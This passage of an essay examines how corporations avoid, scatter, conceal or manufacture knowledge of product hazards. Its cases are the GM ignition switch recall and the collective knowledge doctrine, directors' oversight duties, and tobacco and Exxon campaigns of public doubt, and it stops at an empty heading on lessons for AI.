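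Schachtman Law suggests a more modest reform for cases where the time limit on lawsuits can expire before studies are complete. Plaintiffs could ask a manufacturer whether it believes its product causes a particular disease. If it said no, it could not later argue that people who were already ill had sued too late. This would help against firm A, which would have to admit what it knew, lie, or give up that defence. Firm B could answer that it had no result and did not know. Its customers would have more time to sue, but they would still have to find somebody to run the test.

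## Collective knowledge and the GM ignition switch

Firm B has no test result because it cancelled the test. A large company can also lack an answer because different employees know different parts of it and no one puts them together. Some engineers at General Motors (GM) knew that an ignition switch slipped out of position too easily, and some employees knew that the airbags stopped working when it did. GM took more than a decade to recall the cars. Under the theory of collective knowledge, a corporation knows the sum of what its employees know, so GM would have known of the danger long before anyone there worked it out.

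### A switch below specification

GM's board hired Anton Valukas, a former federal prosecutor, to find out why the recall took so long. His *Report to Board of Directors of General Motors Company* (Valukas, 2014) described years of confusion and delay. In September 2015, GM admitted a detailed statement of facts in a deferred prosecution agreement, which prosecutors attached to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Verified Complaint* (2015). Valukas represented GM in that agreement, so his report is not an outsider's account. The statement of facts is safer evidence where the two differ, because GM accepted it against its own interest.

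In 2001 GM specified that turning the key from "Run" to "Accessory", which shuts off the engine, should take a torque (turning force) of at least 15 newton-centimetres. The supplier's early switches repeatedly failed that test. The supplier warned that a fix could cause delay and extra cost. The GM engineer in charge, whom Fortune (2014) identified as Ray DeGiorgio, replied that he was "tired of the switch from hell" and told the supplier to "maintain present course". GM put the switch into the Saturn Ion, which went on sale in 2002, and later into the Chevrolet Cobalt and other small cars.

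Drivers soon complained that their engines cut out on the road. In June 2005 two of GM's safety executives drove a Cobalt and found that a knee could knock the key out of Run, cutting the power steering and power brakes. GM's engineers decided that this was not a safety problem, so they could weigh the cost of a fix. They closed their first inquiry in March 2005 because no solution offered "an acceptable business case", and GM rejected a change to the key that would have cost less than a dollar a car. Valukas wrote that cost "would have been immaterial" if GM had categorised the problem properly, according to MPR News' *Engineer's 'switch from hell' began GM recall woes* (2014).

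It is hard to know how honest this mistake was. The Cobalt's performance manager disagreed with it at the time. The Center for Auto Safety, an advocacy group, called the Valukas report a whitewash. Its *CAS Statement on GM Release of Valukas Report* (2014) pointed out that GM had lost a 1976 case in which a judge treated a car that stops running as a safety hazard. But the regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), agreed with GM in 2005 that stalls were not necessarily safety defects.

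GM's next step looks worse. In February 2005, GM had sent dealers a notice that mentioned a "stall". When it replaced the notice with a formal bulletin, a senior manager kept that word out to avoid attracting NHTSA's attention. A dealer who searched for "stall" would not find the bulletin, and only about 430 customers ever received the key insert it recommended.

### The missed link to the airbags

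The module that controlled the airbags lost power when the key moved out of the Run position, and some GM employees understood this by 2001. Valukas (2014), in *Testimony of Anton R. Valukas*, told the Senate that, "amazingly", the engineers who investigated the Cobalt in 2004 and 2005 did not understand this. In July 2004, a mother of three died in an Ion whose airbags failed.

People outside GM were the first to connect the ignition switch's position to the airbag failures. In February 2007, a police officer reporting on a Wisconsin crash that had killed two teenagers wrote that the ignition seemed to have been in Accessory, which had stopped the airbags from deploying. Two months later, researchers at Indiana University reached the same conclusion and cited GM's own service bulletin.

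In April 2006 DeGiorgio approved a new switch with a longer plunger, which made the key harder to turn, but ordered that it keep the old part number, contrary to GM's normal practice. New cars became safer, but older ones stayed on the road with the old switch, and nobody could tell the two switches apart without dismantling them. Investigators then spent years wondering why airbags failed only in the older Cobalts. Ditlow (2014), writing as director of the Center for Auto Safety, argued that the unchanged number also misled NHTSA in 2010, because the complaint rate for what looked like one part had fallen by half.

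NAFUSA's *Valukas Issues GM Internal Investigation Report* (2014) quotes Valukas as saying that the switch problem passed through "an astonishing number" of GM committees and that he could not identify any actual decision-maker. The Vindicator's *Valukas' GM faulty ignition switch report released* describes two habits that employees had named. In the "GM nod", everyone in a meeting agreed to a plan and left with no intention of carrying it out. In the "GM salute", people crossed their arms and pointed at others to show that the responsibility lay elsewhere. GM dismissed 15 employees, but its chief executive, Mary Barra, and Valukas both told Congress that the nodding and saluting went beyond those 15 (Geier, 2014).

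### The lawyers and the recall

GM's lawyers saw the pattern because they handled the claims. By early 2011 an engineer had told them that the airbags in a fatal Tennessee crash failed because the ignition was off. The case carried a risk of punitive damages, and GM settled it three months later. The lawyer responsible for airbag claims grew worried that GM's product investigators were neglecting the problem, and in July 2011 the legal department called them to a meeting, which was an unusual step. The investigator assigned to the problem had made little progress by March 2012.

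Then a group of engineers visited a salvage yard and noticed how easily a Cobalt's key turned. They sent someone to a bait shop for a fishing scale to measure the force needed to turn it. The next day one of the engineers reported that the switch was probably disabling the airbags. Tests with better equipment confirmed the low torque in May 2012. The law gave GM five working days to report a known safety defect, but GM took about 20 months.

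At a lawyers' meeting that July, a newly hired attorney asked why GM had not recalled the Cobalt. Colleagues replied that the engineers were working on a solution, and the new attorney concluded that the legal department had done all it could.

In April 2013 a lawyer for the family of a woman killed in Georgia showed DeGiorgio X-rays of an old switch and a new one, whose plungers differed in length. He denied knowing of any change that would explain the difference. The next day he took two switches apart and saw the difference. GM settled the case for $5 million after an outside adviser warned of a "substantial adverse verdict", according to Insurance Journal (2014).

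GM finally announced a recall on 7 February 2014, for about 700,000 cars, and by March it covered more than two million. GM has acknowledged 15 deaths, while Bloomberg (2015) linked at least 124 to the switch. GM counts only deaths in crashes where the switch may have stopped the front airbags from deploying, which leaves out people who died because they lost power steering.

NHTSA (2014) obtained the maximum legal penalty, $35 million, from GM. Under the 2015 agreement, GM forfeited $900 million, and prosecutors deferred charges of wire fraud and of scheming to conceal the defect from NHTSA. Prosecutors charged no individuals.

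The statement of facts and Valukas's testimony together show who held which piece:

| When | Fact | Who at GM knew it | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 2001 | Airbags shut down when the key leaves Run | Certain employees | Engineers reviewing the stalls did not think of airbags |
| 2001–02 | The switch turned too easily | The switch engineer and some colleagues | GM used it anyway, and Cobalt investigators measured it only in 2012 |
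| 2004–05 | A bumped key could stall the car | Engineers, committees, two safety executives, a safety lawyer | They decided it was not a safety problem |
| April 2006 | New cars had a stronger switch | The switch engineer and some other engineers | Airbag investigators did not find out until 2013 |
| 2009–11 | Ignitions had been off or in Accessory in crashes where airbags failed | Some lawyers, investigators and an airbag engineer | Nobody traced this to low torque |
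| Spring 2012 | The weak switch could disable airbags | The safety director, a safety lawyer and senior investigators | They did not report it |
| January 2014 | GM had to recall the cars | Three vice presidents, who made the decision | They left out the Ion and other models for several weeks |

Valukas and the Justice Department differ on the second row. Valukas said that a single engineer approved the weak switch, while GM admitted to the Justice Department that "certain GM engineers" knew about its weakness before production. An internal report had noted the problem in July 2001.

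### Adding up what employees know

Prosecutors normally hold a company responsible for a federal crime through a particular employee who had the required mental state, as they did with Boeing. Lawyers call this respondeat superior. Under the collective knowledge doctrine, a prosecutor could instead combine what several employees knew, even if none of them knew enough individually.

The leading case is *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987). Banks had to report cash transactions above $10,000, and the Bank of New England had failed to report withdrawals by a customer who cashed several smaller cheques at once. The judge told jurors that if employee A "knows one facet" of the reporting rule, B another and C a third, "the bank knows them all". A federal appeals court upheld the conviction. Nyquist, Bronstein and Woldemichael (2026) note in *How DOJ Is Rethinking Corporate Crime Prosecution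 Tactics* that the court called such an instruction necessary for a large company with a compartmentalised structure. Without it, a bank could avoid a duty by dividing it among enough people.

By 2005 one set of GM employees knew that the key slipped into Accessory, and another knew that Accessory disabled the airbags. The instruction would treat GM as knowing both facts. If it did, it seems to have known, seven years before the visit to the salvage yard, that the switch could cause its airbags to fail.

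But that last step is an inference, and nobody at GM seems to have made it. Even one person can know two facts for years without seeing what follows from them. Adding up the facts that employees know therefore doesn't show that their company has drawn the conclusion, and GM needed the conclusion to see that it should recall the cars. The theory works better for a rule like the bank's, where the employees' pieces of knowledge add up to the rule itself.

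Treating knowledge as collective also requires deciding whose knowledge to combine. GM went bankrupt in 2009, and a new company bought its assets. In the 2015 agreement, the new company admitted facts about what people at the old one knew but did not concede that this knowledge counted as its own.

#### Why courts resist

Suppose one employee certifies to a government agency that their company has no conflict of interest. A second employee knows of a conflict but has never heard of the certificate. The company has made a false statement, but neither employee has lied. If a court combines what they know and concludes that the company lied, it finds the company dishonest even though everyone in it was honest.

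A federal appeals court in Washington refused to combine employees' knowledge in this way in *United States v. Science Applications International Corp.* (2010), a civil case under the False Claims Act about a contractor's undisclosed conflicts of interest. The court objected to proving scienter by "piecing together scraps of 'innocent' knowledge" from officials who may never have had contact with each other. It thought this would impose liability for a loose kind of constructive knowledge, which is knowledge the law attributes to someone who lacks it. The Act does cover deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard, but a plaintiff has to prove that the company was at fault in one of these ways.

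*Bank of New England* supports aggregating employees' knowledge less than its famous jury instruction suggests. The crime required willfulness as well as knowledge. For willfulness, the appeals court relied on one head teller, who knew the transactions were reportable and once did not file a report because the man was "a good customer".

The prosecution of the California utility Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) seemed to go further. A PG&E gas pipeline exploded in 2010, killing eight people. Prosecutors told a grand jury, which decides whether to bring charges, that it could find a willful breach of pipeline safety law in the actions of all the company's employees taken together. In 2015 a judge refused to dismiss the charges. Some commentators took this as approval of "collective intent", the idea that a company can have a guilty purpose that no employee had.

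The ruling was narrower than that. The judge applied a very deferential standard, because courts rarely dismiss charges over what a prosecutor told a grand jury. He also said that the prosecutor had not asked the grand jurors to combine innocent pieces of information, and that they could consider whether employees had known of a legal duty and disregarded it. At the 2016 trial, the final instructions let jurors find that PG&E had acted willfully only if a particular employee had. The jury convicted PG&E on several counts, but not on a theory of collective intent. Nyquist and colleagues conclude that the doctrine has a limited role, if any, in crimes that require an intent to break the law. They work for a firm that defends companies, but the jury instructions support their conclusion.

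#### The Justice Department's change of emphasis

In June 2025 Matthew Galeotti, then head of the Justice Department's Criminal Division, said that enforcement of the foreign bribery law should focus on individual misconduct rather than "collective knowledge theories". In guidelines from the same month, the department told prosecutors not to "attribute nonspecific malfeasance to corporate structures". That December, Galeotti and Deputy Attorney General Todd Blanche said that prosecutors should generally seek a criminal resolution with a company only if they also have enough evidence to charge an individual, though Galeotti allowed for exceptions.

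The department wanted to charge individuals long before the 2025 policy. Open Casebook's *Enforcement of Regulations against Corporations* reproduces a 2015 memo by Sally Yates, then deputy attorney general, who warned that large companies spread responsibility so widely that investigators struggle to prove what any one person knew. Yates told prosecutors to try harder to identify the individuals responsible. The 2025 policy goes further and nearly requires evidence against an individual before prosecutors can pursue the company. GM signed its agreement a week after the Yates memo, and no employee faced charges. Under the 2025 policy, prosecutors would have had to show that they could charge someone, or justify an exception.

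The GM prosecution, however, did not depend on collective knowledge. The charges cover conduct from spring 2012 onward, when the safety director and others knew all the relevant facts. Prosecutors would have needed collective knowledge only to charge GM over earlier years, which they did not do.

### Accidental, tolerated and arranged ignorance

Critics of collective knowledge have a good case when knowledge is scattered by accident, but companies can also leave it scattered or scatter it on purpose. Suppose a chemist at a solvent maker knows that the solvent releases a certain gas when heated, and a toxicologist in another building knows that the gas causes cancer.

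The company's ignorance is accidental if nobody has noticed that the two facts are related. It is tolerated if managers know that the two laboratories never talk and that hazards have been missed before, but do nothing. It is arranged if managers split up the work so that nobody will learn both facts.

Arranged ignorance is strategic ignorance achieved by dividing up work. The manager who split the work acted to avoid an answer, much like firm B's managers, and counts as willfully blind if they also thought a hazard highly probable. A court then has a culpable individual and does not need to combine what different employees knew. Courts that reject aggregation have left room for this approach. Nyquist and colleagues advise companies to avoid even appearing to take advantage of silos, because prosecutors may treat the silos as intentional.

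Tolerated ignorance is harder to classify, because the classification depends on why managers tolerate it. If they are overworked or complacent, they are negligent, or reckless if they saw the danger. If they avoid finding out because they expect bad news, their ignorance is strategic. An investigator can compare how the company handles information it wants with how it handles information it doesn't. Poor communication is a weak excuse if sales figures reach executives overnight but injury reports take three years.

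#### Where GM falls

GM's failure to connect the stalls with the airbags in 2004 and 2005 looks accidental. The engineers discussed the stalls openly, and GM had little to gain from missing the connection because a cheap change to the key would have greatly reduced the problem.

From 2007 GM seems to have tolerated its ignorance. That spring NHTSA asked GM about the high number of airbag complaints. GM asked an engineer to keep track of the crashes, but its product investigators did not follow up. In March 2010 GM recalled Cobalts for an unrelated steering fault and accepted that losing power steering was by itself a safety defect. Many employees had known for years that the switch caused the same loss, but GM did not reconsider the switch. Valukas found that staff showed no urgency as deaths mounted and failed to use information in GM's own databases. An expert working for the Georgia family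 solved the mystery with little effort, by taking two switches apart and comparing them.

There is some evidence that people deliberately kept GM ignorant. The new switch kept the old part number, which hid the change from investigators, but one engineer made that decision, and he may have been protecting himself rather than the company. Jennings and Trautman's *Ethical Culture and Legal Liability* also discusses a "don't take notes" culture. Some employees told Valukas's team that they took no notes at safety meetings because they believed the lawyers did not want any. This would make it harder for one group to learn what another knew, but it does not prove that anyone designed GM to stay ignorant.

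After spring 2012, GM concealed the defect. Only a committee of three vice presidents could decide that a car had a safety defect, and no employee could report one to NHTSA without that decision. GM admitted that staff took "affirmative steps" to keep the switch outside the normal recall process while they prepared to explain and manage the problem. The company therefore had no official finding to report, although its safety director knew about the defect. In October 2012 GM staff, including the safety director, assured NHTSA that the recall process was prompt and methodical.

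Valukas found no deliberate cover-up. His conclusion is plausible for most of the decade but hard to reconcile with those 20 months.

### Other ways to read a corporate mind

Mihailis Diamantis, a law professor, thinks courts are wrong to treat a company as a set of individual employees. In *Corporate Criminal Minds* (2016), Diamantis draws on research showing that people readily attribute mental states to groups, and proposes that jurors do the same in court. They would infer what the company knew or intended from what it did and the circumstances in which it acted, as they would with a human defendant.

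On this account, a jury could consider that GM strengthened the switch in new cars, left it unchanged in old ones and kept the word "stall" out of its bulletin. If a lone mechanic had done all this, most people would conclude that he knew his switch was dangerous. That inference seems right about the stalls, but it could mislead jurors about the airbags, because they might see one person's plan in the actions of several people who had not spoken to each other.

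A later article, *The Extended Corporate Mind* (2020), borrows the philosophical idea that a notebook can be part of its owner's memory. Diamantis argues that the software a company uses to do its employees' work can be part of the company's mind. If databases count too, GM may have known things that no employee had read. Counting them would encourage companies to search their records, but might also encourage them to keep fewer.

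### The directors' duty to have a reporting system

Under Delaware law, which Boeing's shareholders relied on and which also governs many other large American companies, a court can fault a board for its ignorance without treating it as if it had known. The rule comes from *Caremark* (1996), a Delaware Court of Chancery case about a healthcare company whose employees had broken the law. A shareholder has to show that the directors utterly failed to set up a reporting system, or that they set one up and then consciously ignored it, not merely that the system was poor.

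For years such suits nearly always failed. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court let one proceed against directors of Blue Bell, an ice-cream maker whose products had caused a listeria outbreak that killed three people. According to the complaint, managers had received positive tests for the bacteria, but the board had no food safety committee, did not regularly discuss food safety and did not require managers to report such results. The court reasoned that a company making only ice cream has to watch food safety closely.

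In a *Caremark* suit, the court examines what directors did to keep themselves informed, so there is no need to combine what different employees knew. Such suits also remove some of the benefit of keeping the board uninformed. At the House hearing on GM, Representative Diana DeGette argued that the top executives' ignorance was "nothing to be proud of" and did not absolve them (House Committee on Energy and Commerce, *The GM Ignition Switch Recall*, 2016).

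But GM's directors were not held liable under the duty. GM's board rarely discussed vehicle safety beyond periodic reviews of product quality, according to the American Bankruptcy Institute's *GMs Board Is Seen as Slow in Reacting to Safety Crisis*. Shareholders sued, and in 2015 the Court of Chancery dismissed the case because GM had a system for reporting risks, even if a better one would have brought the switch to the board's attention. *Marchand*, decided four years later, might have made the case closer, since safety is as central to a car maker as clean equipment is to an ice-cream maker. Even so, Blue Bell's board allegedly had no system for overseeing food safety, whereas GM had many committees.

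## Uncertainty manufactured by tobacco and fossil-fuel companies

GM mostly said little about its ignition switch, but the American cigarette makers addressed the public directly. In January 1954 they bought full-page newspaper advertisements about whether smoking causes lung cancer, and for more than forty years they kept telling smokers that the question was open.

A firm manufactures uncertainty by exaggerating doubt in public, sometimes at great expense, rather than by staying silent. It aims to make other people unsure, but it needn't be ignorant and may have little doubt itself. Suppose firm A withholds a positive cancer test and advertises that "scientists disagree about solvents and cancer". It is then both hiding a result and manufacturing doubt. If a court made it publish the test, it could still pay consultants to attack the findings. The advertisement may even be literally true,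 since some scientist usually disagrees, but it misleads readers about how strong the evidence is.

### The Frank Statement and the research council

In 1999 the US government sued nine cigarette manufacturers and two trade bodies under a racketeering statute, alleging that they had defrauded smokers for decades. After a nine-month trial with nearly 14,000 exhibits, Judge Kessler ruled against the companies in *U.S. v. Philip Morris USA, Inc* (2006). The D.C. Circuit appeals court upheld most of the decision in *United States of America v. Philip Morris USA Inc* (2009). The Department of Justice's *Proof Brief for the United States of America*, written for that appeal, is a useful guide that cites the judge's numbered findings, though it gives only the government's side.

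In December 1953 the heads of five cigarette companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York because research linking smoking to lung cancer was worrying their customers. They hired a public relations firm, Hill & Knowlton, and agreed that none of them would advertise its cigarettes as less risky than the others'. A planning memo included the joke that no company would call its brand less likely to cause "you-know-what". Without that agreement, a company with a safer cigarette would have had a reason to advertise the difference, and smokers might have concluded that the other brands were riskier.

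The companies published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" on 4 January 1954. It said that the authorities did not agree on what caused lung cancer, that there was no proof that cigarettes were one cause, and that many scientists questioned the statistics. The companies added that they believed their products were "not injurious to health".

They also set up a research committee, later called the Council for Tobacco Research. According to *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature*, the head of the public relations firm, John Hill, persuaded the chief executives to support science rather than shun it, and to use it to sow doubt. The council paid for research under a name that sounded independent, although the companies' executives sat on its board. Some of its money went to "special projects", which aimed to produce favourable results and witnesses for lawsuits.

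A second body, the Tobacco Institute, handled much of the publicity, and the companies paid it more than $600 million between 1958 and 1999. Its advice on what stories to promote was "Controversy! Contradiction! Other factors! Unknowns!" Brown & Williamson wrote in a memo that "Doubt is our product" and explained that doubt was the best way to compete with the facts in the public's mind. Historians usually date the memo to 1969, though the Department of Justice dates it to 1967. The companies didn't need to convince anyone that cigarettes were safe. A senior Philip Morris executive wrote that talk of contradictions and further research would give smokers a "psychological crutch" to keep smoking.

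Meanwhile, people inside the companies were reaching firmer conclusions. The examples below come from the appeals court and the Department of Justice.

| Company | In private | In public |
|---|---|---|
| Philip Morris | 1958: the research director wrote that evidence was building up that heavy smoking contributes to lung cancer | 1967: the general counsel said nobody had found an ingredient in smoke that causes human disease |
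| Reynolds | 1962: company scientists called the evidence against cigarette smoke "overwhelming" | 1984: a press release called the link between smoking and disease an open controversy |
| Philip Morris | 1969: a senior scientist told executives that women who smoke have smaller babies, and that this harms the children later | 1971: the president denied on television that smoking was a hazard to pregnant women or their infants |

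### Research the companies avoided

Tobacco companies also practised strategic ignorance and concealment. Guardino, who searched their internal documents for evidence of lawyers' role, found that the companies often did no safety research, or did it and kept the results from doctors and the public.

The best evidence of strategic ignorance is the manufacturers' "gentleman's agreement" not to do biological research in their own laboratories. *Pure Smoke* (Givelber, 2005) quotes an account of testimony by Helmut Wakeham, who ran research at Philip Morris. Wakeham conceded he had once written that the industry's scientists could have made a "vital" contribution, but that "the liability suit situation" had prevented it. This is a rare case of a senior employee recording that his firm avoided research because of what it might reveal in court.

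Tobacco companies can be called ignorant even though their scientists already believed that smoking caused disease. A firm can know that its product is dangerous and still avoid learning how dangerous it is, which ingredients are to blame, or whether it could make a safer version. Answers to those questions might have saved lives, but they would also have helped plaintiffs.

According to a lawyers' summary that Givelber quotes, Liggett, one of the manufacturers, developed a cigarette that its researchers expected to be safer, but cancelled the launch because it feared lawsuits and its competitors pressured it. Judge Kessler found the evidence of deception overwhelming, but did not accept the government's broader claim that the companies had deliberately chosen not to sell feasible, less hazardous designs.

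The agreement on biological research also had exceptions. According to *The Toxic Effects of Cigarette Additives. Philip Morris' Project Mix Reconsidered*, tobacco companies had been doing animal research since at least the 1960s, partly to find and remove the chemicals that caused cancer. In the 1980s Philip Morris routinely tested smoke on rodents at laboratories in Germany and Belgium.

Philip Morris had bought the German laboratory, in Cologne, after Wakeham recommended it in 1970 as a place to do things "which we are reluctant to do in this country". The company still knew what the laboratory found, because it received the results. In the early 1980s the laboratory found that the smoke drifting from the tip of a cigarette was more toxic than the smoke that smokers inhale. Suzaynn Schick and Stanton Glantz reported in the journal *Tobacco Control* in 2005 that Philip Morris did not publish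 those experiments. Withholding them was concealment, although by 1997 the company was preparing to publish some of the laboratory's later results.

Secondhand smoke gave the tobacco companies a motive to combine all three kinds of conduct. They had no objective science to support their public position, and they worried that their own studies would produce unfavourable results. So they jointly created the Center for Indoor Air Research, which could fund studies while appearing independent.

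#### A nicotine laboratory closes

In 1980 Philip Morris hired a psychologist, Victor DeNoble, to study nicotine in rats. He and his colleague Paul Mele found that rats would press a lever to give themselves nicotine, which is one sign that a drug may be addictive. The company made DeNoble withdraw a paper on the subject from a scientific journal, and in 1984 it closed the laboratory. The company's lawyers later wrote to both men accusing them of breaking their confidentiality agreements.

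Philip Morris concealed a result it already had when it withdrew the paper and warned the scientists. By contrast, when it closed the laboratory, it prevented new results, as firm B did by cancelling its test. If the company closed the laboratory because it feared what further rat experiments might show, that was strategic ignorance. An outsider who knew only that Philip Morris had stopped studying nicotine in rats could not have known that it already had a result.

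#### Research under the lawyers' control

Lawyers helped to choose the special projects and ran separate accounts that paid for research. In *Haines v. Liggett*, a 1992 ruling reproduced by PBS, a federal judge found evidence that the industry had moved research that might incriminate smoking into special projects to keep it secret under attorney-client privilege. This privilege protects confidential communications between lawyers and clients, and a firm abuses it by treating laboratory results as legal advice just to hide them. An appeals court set the ruling aside and removed the judge from the case because his opinion's harsh language made him appear biased. Kessler also found that lawyers and other employees had destroyed documents and suppressed research, and those findings are safer evidence because they followed a full trial.

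The companies seem to have used doubt mainly on harms for which outsiders already had strong evidence, such as lung cancer. Secrecy was more useful where outsiders knew less, because there was little public evidence to dispute. This was the case with "light" cigarettes. Smokers who switch to them tend to inhale more deeply and smoke more, so they take in about as much tar as before. For some time the companies understood this better than regulators did, and hardly anyone outside the industry had the evidence. William Farone, a former Philip Morris research director, testified that his supervisors tried to stop the company from acknowledging the effect in public.

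### What Exxon's scientists projected

Fossil-fuel companies also had early warnings. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recounts that the American Petroleum Institute, an industry body, commissioned a 1968 report that linked rising carbon dioxide to rising temperatures and melting ice caps. In 1980 an engineer told an institute task force that climate change could "bring world economic growth to a halt". Six months later the institute published a booklet that favoured expanding fossil fuels and played down the risk.

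The most detailed research concerns Exxon, which merged with Mobil in 1999. In 2017 Geoffrey Supran and Naomi Oreskes, then both at Harvard, published a study of 187 documents on climate change from Exxon, Mobil and ExxonMobil, dating from 1977 to 2014. Allowing for reasonable expressions of doubt, they found that 83% of the peer-reviewed papers and 80% of the internal documents acknowledged that climate change is real and caused by humans. Only 12% of the companies' editorial-style advertisements in the *New York Times* did so, while 81% expressed doubt.

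Those figures do not suggest simple concealment, because Exxon's scientists published in journals that anyone could read. But far more people read the *New York Times* than climate journals, so a firm can be open with specialists and still mislead the public.

ExxonMobil rejected the study. A consultant it hired argued that the method was unreliable, and one of its vice presidents objected in a published comment that the study had treated Exxon and Mobil as one company. Many of the advertisements were Mobil's and appeared before the merger. The objection is serious because what Exxon's scientists believed cannot show that Mobil was insincere. Supran and Oreskes then analysed the companies separately and concluded that Exxon, Mobil and ExxonMobil had each misled the public.

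In a further study, published in *Science* in 2023, Supran, Stefan Rahmstorf and Oreskes compared global warming projections that Exxon and ExxonMobil scientists had reported between 1977 and 2003 with the temperatures that followed. The projections came from seven internal memos and five peer-reviewed publications. Between 63% and 83% of them were accurate, depending on the test. (Bommasani and colleagues give the same range, but describe it as the accuracy of the modelling rather than the share of projections that were accurate.) On average, the scientists projected warming of 0.20 ± 0.04°C per decade, which matched the projections of academic and government scientists.

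The researchers also calculated skill scores, which measure how much better a projection did than an assumption of no warming at all. Roughly, the score is:

skill = 1 − |projected warming − actual warming| / actual warming

If the world warmed by 0.20°C per decade, a model that had projected 0.15°C would score 1 − 0.05/0.20, or 75%. The company's projections averaged roughly 70%, while the forecasts that NASA scientist James Hansen presented to Congress in 1988 scored between 38% and 66%.

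Exxon's scientists were clearly good at their jobs, but the study does not show how confident they were, because a forecast can turn out right even if the forecasters had good reason to be unsure of it. Bommasani and colleagues overstate the case when they call the energy companies' internal evidence "conclusive", and elsewhere they call the consequences the companies had documented "speculative". The comparison with the companies' public statements is more damaging. Exxon's chief executive, Lee Raymond, said in a 1997 speech in Beijing that the earth was cooler than it had been 20 years earlier, and in 2000 ExxonMobil ran an advertisement headed "Unsettled Science".

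### ExxonMobil in court

ExxonMobil responded to the 2023 study by saying that people who claim "Exxon knew" are wrong. It also pointed to its 2019 victory in a New York court, where the judge praised its employees' diligence.

In that narrower case, the state's attorney general accused ExxonMobil of telling investors that it used one estimate of the future cost of carbon regulation while using a lower one internally. The main statute did not require proof of intent to deceive, but Justice Barry Ostrager still ruled that the state had not shown that the company misled a reasonable investor. He called it a securities fraud case, not a climate change case, and wrote that he was not absolving ExxonMobil of responsibility for contributing to climate change. The judgment clears the company of the alleged accounting deception but has little bearing on the advertisements.

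Cities, counties and states have brought many other suits. The city and county of Boulder, Colorado, sued Exxon Mobil and Suncor, a Canadian oil company, in 2018 over damage from climate change. The companies asked the US Supreme Court to block the suit (CBS News, *Supreme Court to weigh energy companies' bid to end Boulder climate-change lawsuit*), and the justices heard arguments on 5 October 2026. More than two dozen similar claims could depend on the ruling, according to *Supreme Court Weighs Landmark Climate Deception Case Against Oil Companies* (Kusnetz, 2026).

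*Big Oil And Boulder, Colorado Face Off At US Supreme Court* (Drugmand, 2026) reports that some justices seemed sceptical of the companies' broader constitutional arguments. But Ford (2026), in *The Supreme Court Splinters in an Important Climate Case*, thought the outcome was still open after the hearing. The justices are considering whether suits like Boulder's can go ahead, not whether the companies deceived anyone. A win for the companies would not change the historical evidence, but it could stop plaintiffs from obtaining more of the companies' internal files.

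### How to prove that a firm manufactured doubt

The most direct proof of manufactured uncertainty is evidence that the speaker knew better. Philip Morris's president had received the research on smoking during pregnancy two years before he denied the hazard on television. The Tobacco Institute's head of public relations warned the institute's president in writing that their position might lead to "a finding" that they were making false or misleading statements.

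Such documents are rare, so courts often have to infer what a speaker knew. In the tobacco case, the D.C. Circuit said a court may infer that a senior executive intended to deceive if he publicly denied a conclusion that his company's research repeatedly supported and its internal memos accepted, even without proof that the memos reached him. The judges were doubtful about "collective intent", the theory that later came up in the PG&E case, but thought they didn't need it here. Chief executives and heads of research would be expected to know about their company's main research, and reckless disregard for the truth was enough anyway.

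Lorillard (2010), one of the manufacturers, asked the Supreme Court to review this reasoning. It argued that nobody had identified an individual who intended to defraud, and that the statements were opinions on scientific disputes or true on at least one reasonable reading. The Court declined to hear the case. Lorillard's concern is reasonable in general, because a firm should be able to dispute a study without facing a fraud suit, but an opinion can still be fraudulent if the speaker does not hold it.

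#### Who pays for the research

Paying for research proves little by itself about a firm's motives, since a firm that wanted to know whether its product was dangerous would pay for research too. Who chose the projects and what happened to the bad results matter more. A firm that lets scientists choose the studies and publish whatever they find is probably funding research in good faith. When litigators choose the studies and withhold worrying results under legal privilege, the firm is probably paying for arguments that support its side.

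A fair investigator also has to look at the whole research programme. A council could fund a hundred sound studies of other causes of lung cancer, such as genes and air pollution, without any of the scientists doing anything wrong. The public could still be misled if nobody funded comparable work on cigarettes.

#### A standard of proof that moves

A firm can also keep a question open by asking for more evidence whenever new evidence appears. In 1954 the cigarette makers called the statistics on smoking questionable. By 1967 Philip Morris's general counsel objected that nobody had found the particular ingredient responsible. In 1990, after decades of further research, an industry publication still claimed that science had not "conclusively established" that smoking causes disease.

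Careful scientists also ask for better evidence, and they sometimes change their objections after learning something new. An honest sceptic should be able to say in advance what result would change their mind, and then accept that result if it arrives. It also helps to compare the standard of evidence a firm applies in public with the one it uses for its own decisions. Philip Morris hired Farone in 1976 partly to help develop a less hazardous cigarette, and he took this as an implicit admission that its existing cigarettes were causing disease. The company apparently thought the evidence of harm justified a research programme but not informing smokers.

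The tobacco company Liggett eventually admitted that smoking causes cancer and is addictive, while the other manufacturers went on disputing the science. Those manufacturers could hardly claim that a company in their position was unable to reach the same conclusion.

### Real disagreement and hindsight

Some of the early doubt was genuine. Kessler found that scientists had not reached a consensus on smoking between 1953 and 1964, when a report by the US Surgeon General settled the matter. The Frank Statement's claim in 1954 that the authorities disagreed was therefore fairly well founded. The companies had by then identified carcinogens in cigarette smoke, but this did not prove that people inhaled enough of them to get cancer. Even the Department of Justice acknowledged that the companies may have hoped further research would clear their product.

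Kessler still found that the companies began to deny and distort the evidence in the 1950s. The two findings are compatible, because a firm can exaggerate real doubt. A company that thinks a danger is 70% likely but tells its customers they have no good reason to worry is misleading them, even if the scientific debate continues. The deception became much clearer after 1964, and by 1984 Reynolds had no comparable excuse for claiming there was an "open controversy".

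Whether a company's statement about climate change was defensible also depends on when the company made it. In 1990 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate science, said that the warming observed by then could be largely due to natural variability. An oil company that said so that year was repeating the mainstream view. In 1995 the panel concluded that the balance of evidence suggested a discernible human influence on climate, so the same statement was much less defensible in 1997. Scientists still disagreed about how much warming to expect, and a company could honestly say so.

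Hindsight makes old documents look clearer than they were. Lawyers and historians search millions of pages for the most striking sentences, and a memo that turned out to be right attracts more attention than one that turned out to be wrong. Employees of a large company often disagree, so an investigator can nearly always find someone who predicted the disaster. The cigarette makers' files are much stronger evidence than one engineer's alarming email would be, because the same conclusion recurs over decades at several companies. The 2023 study of Exxon also reduces selection bias by scoring all the projections the researchers found rather than only the best ones.

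### Tobacco and oil as lessons for AI

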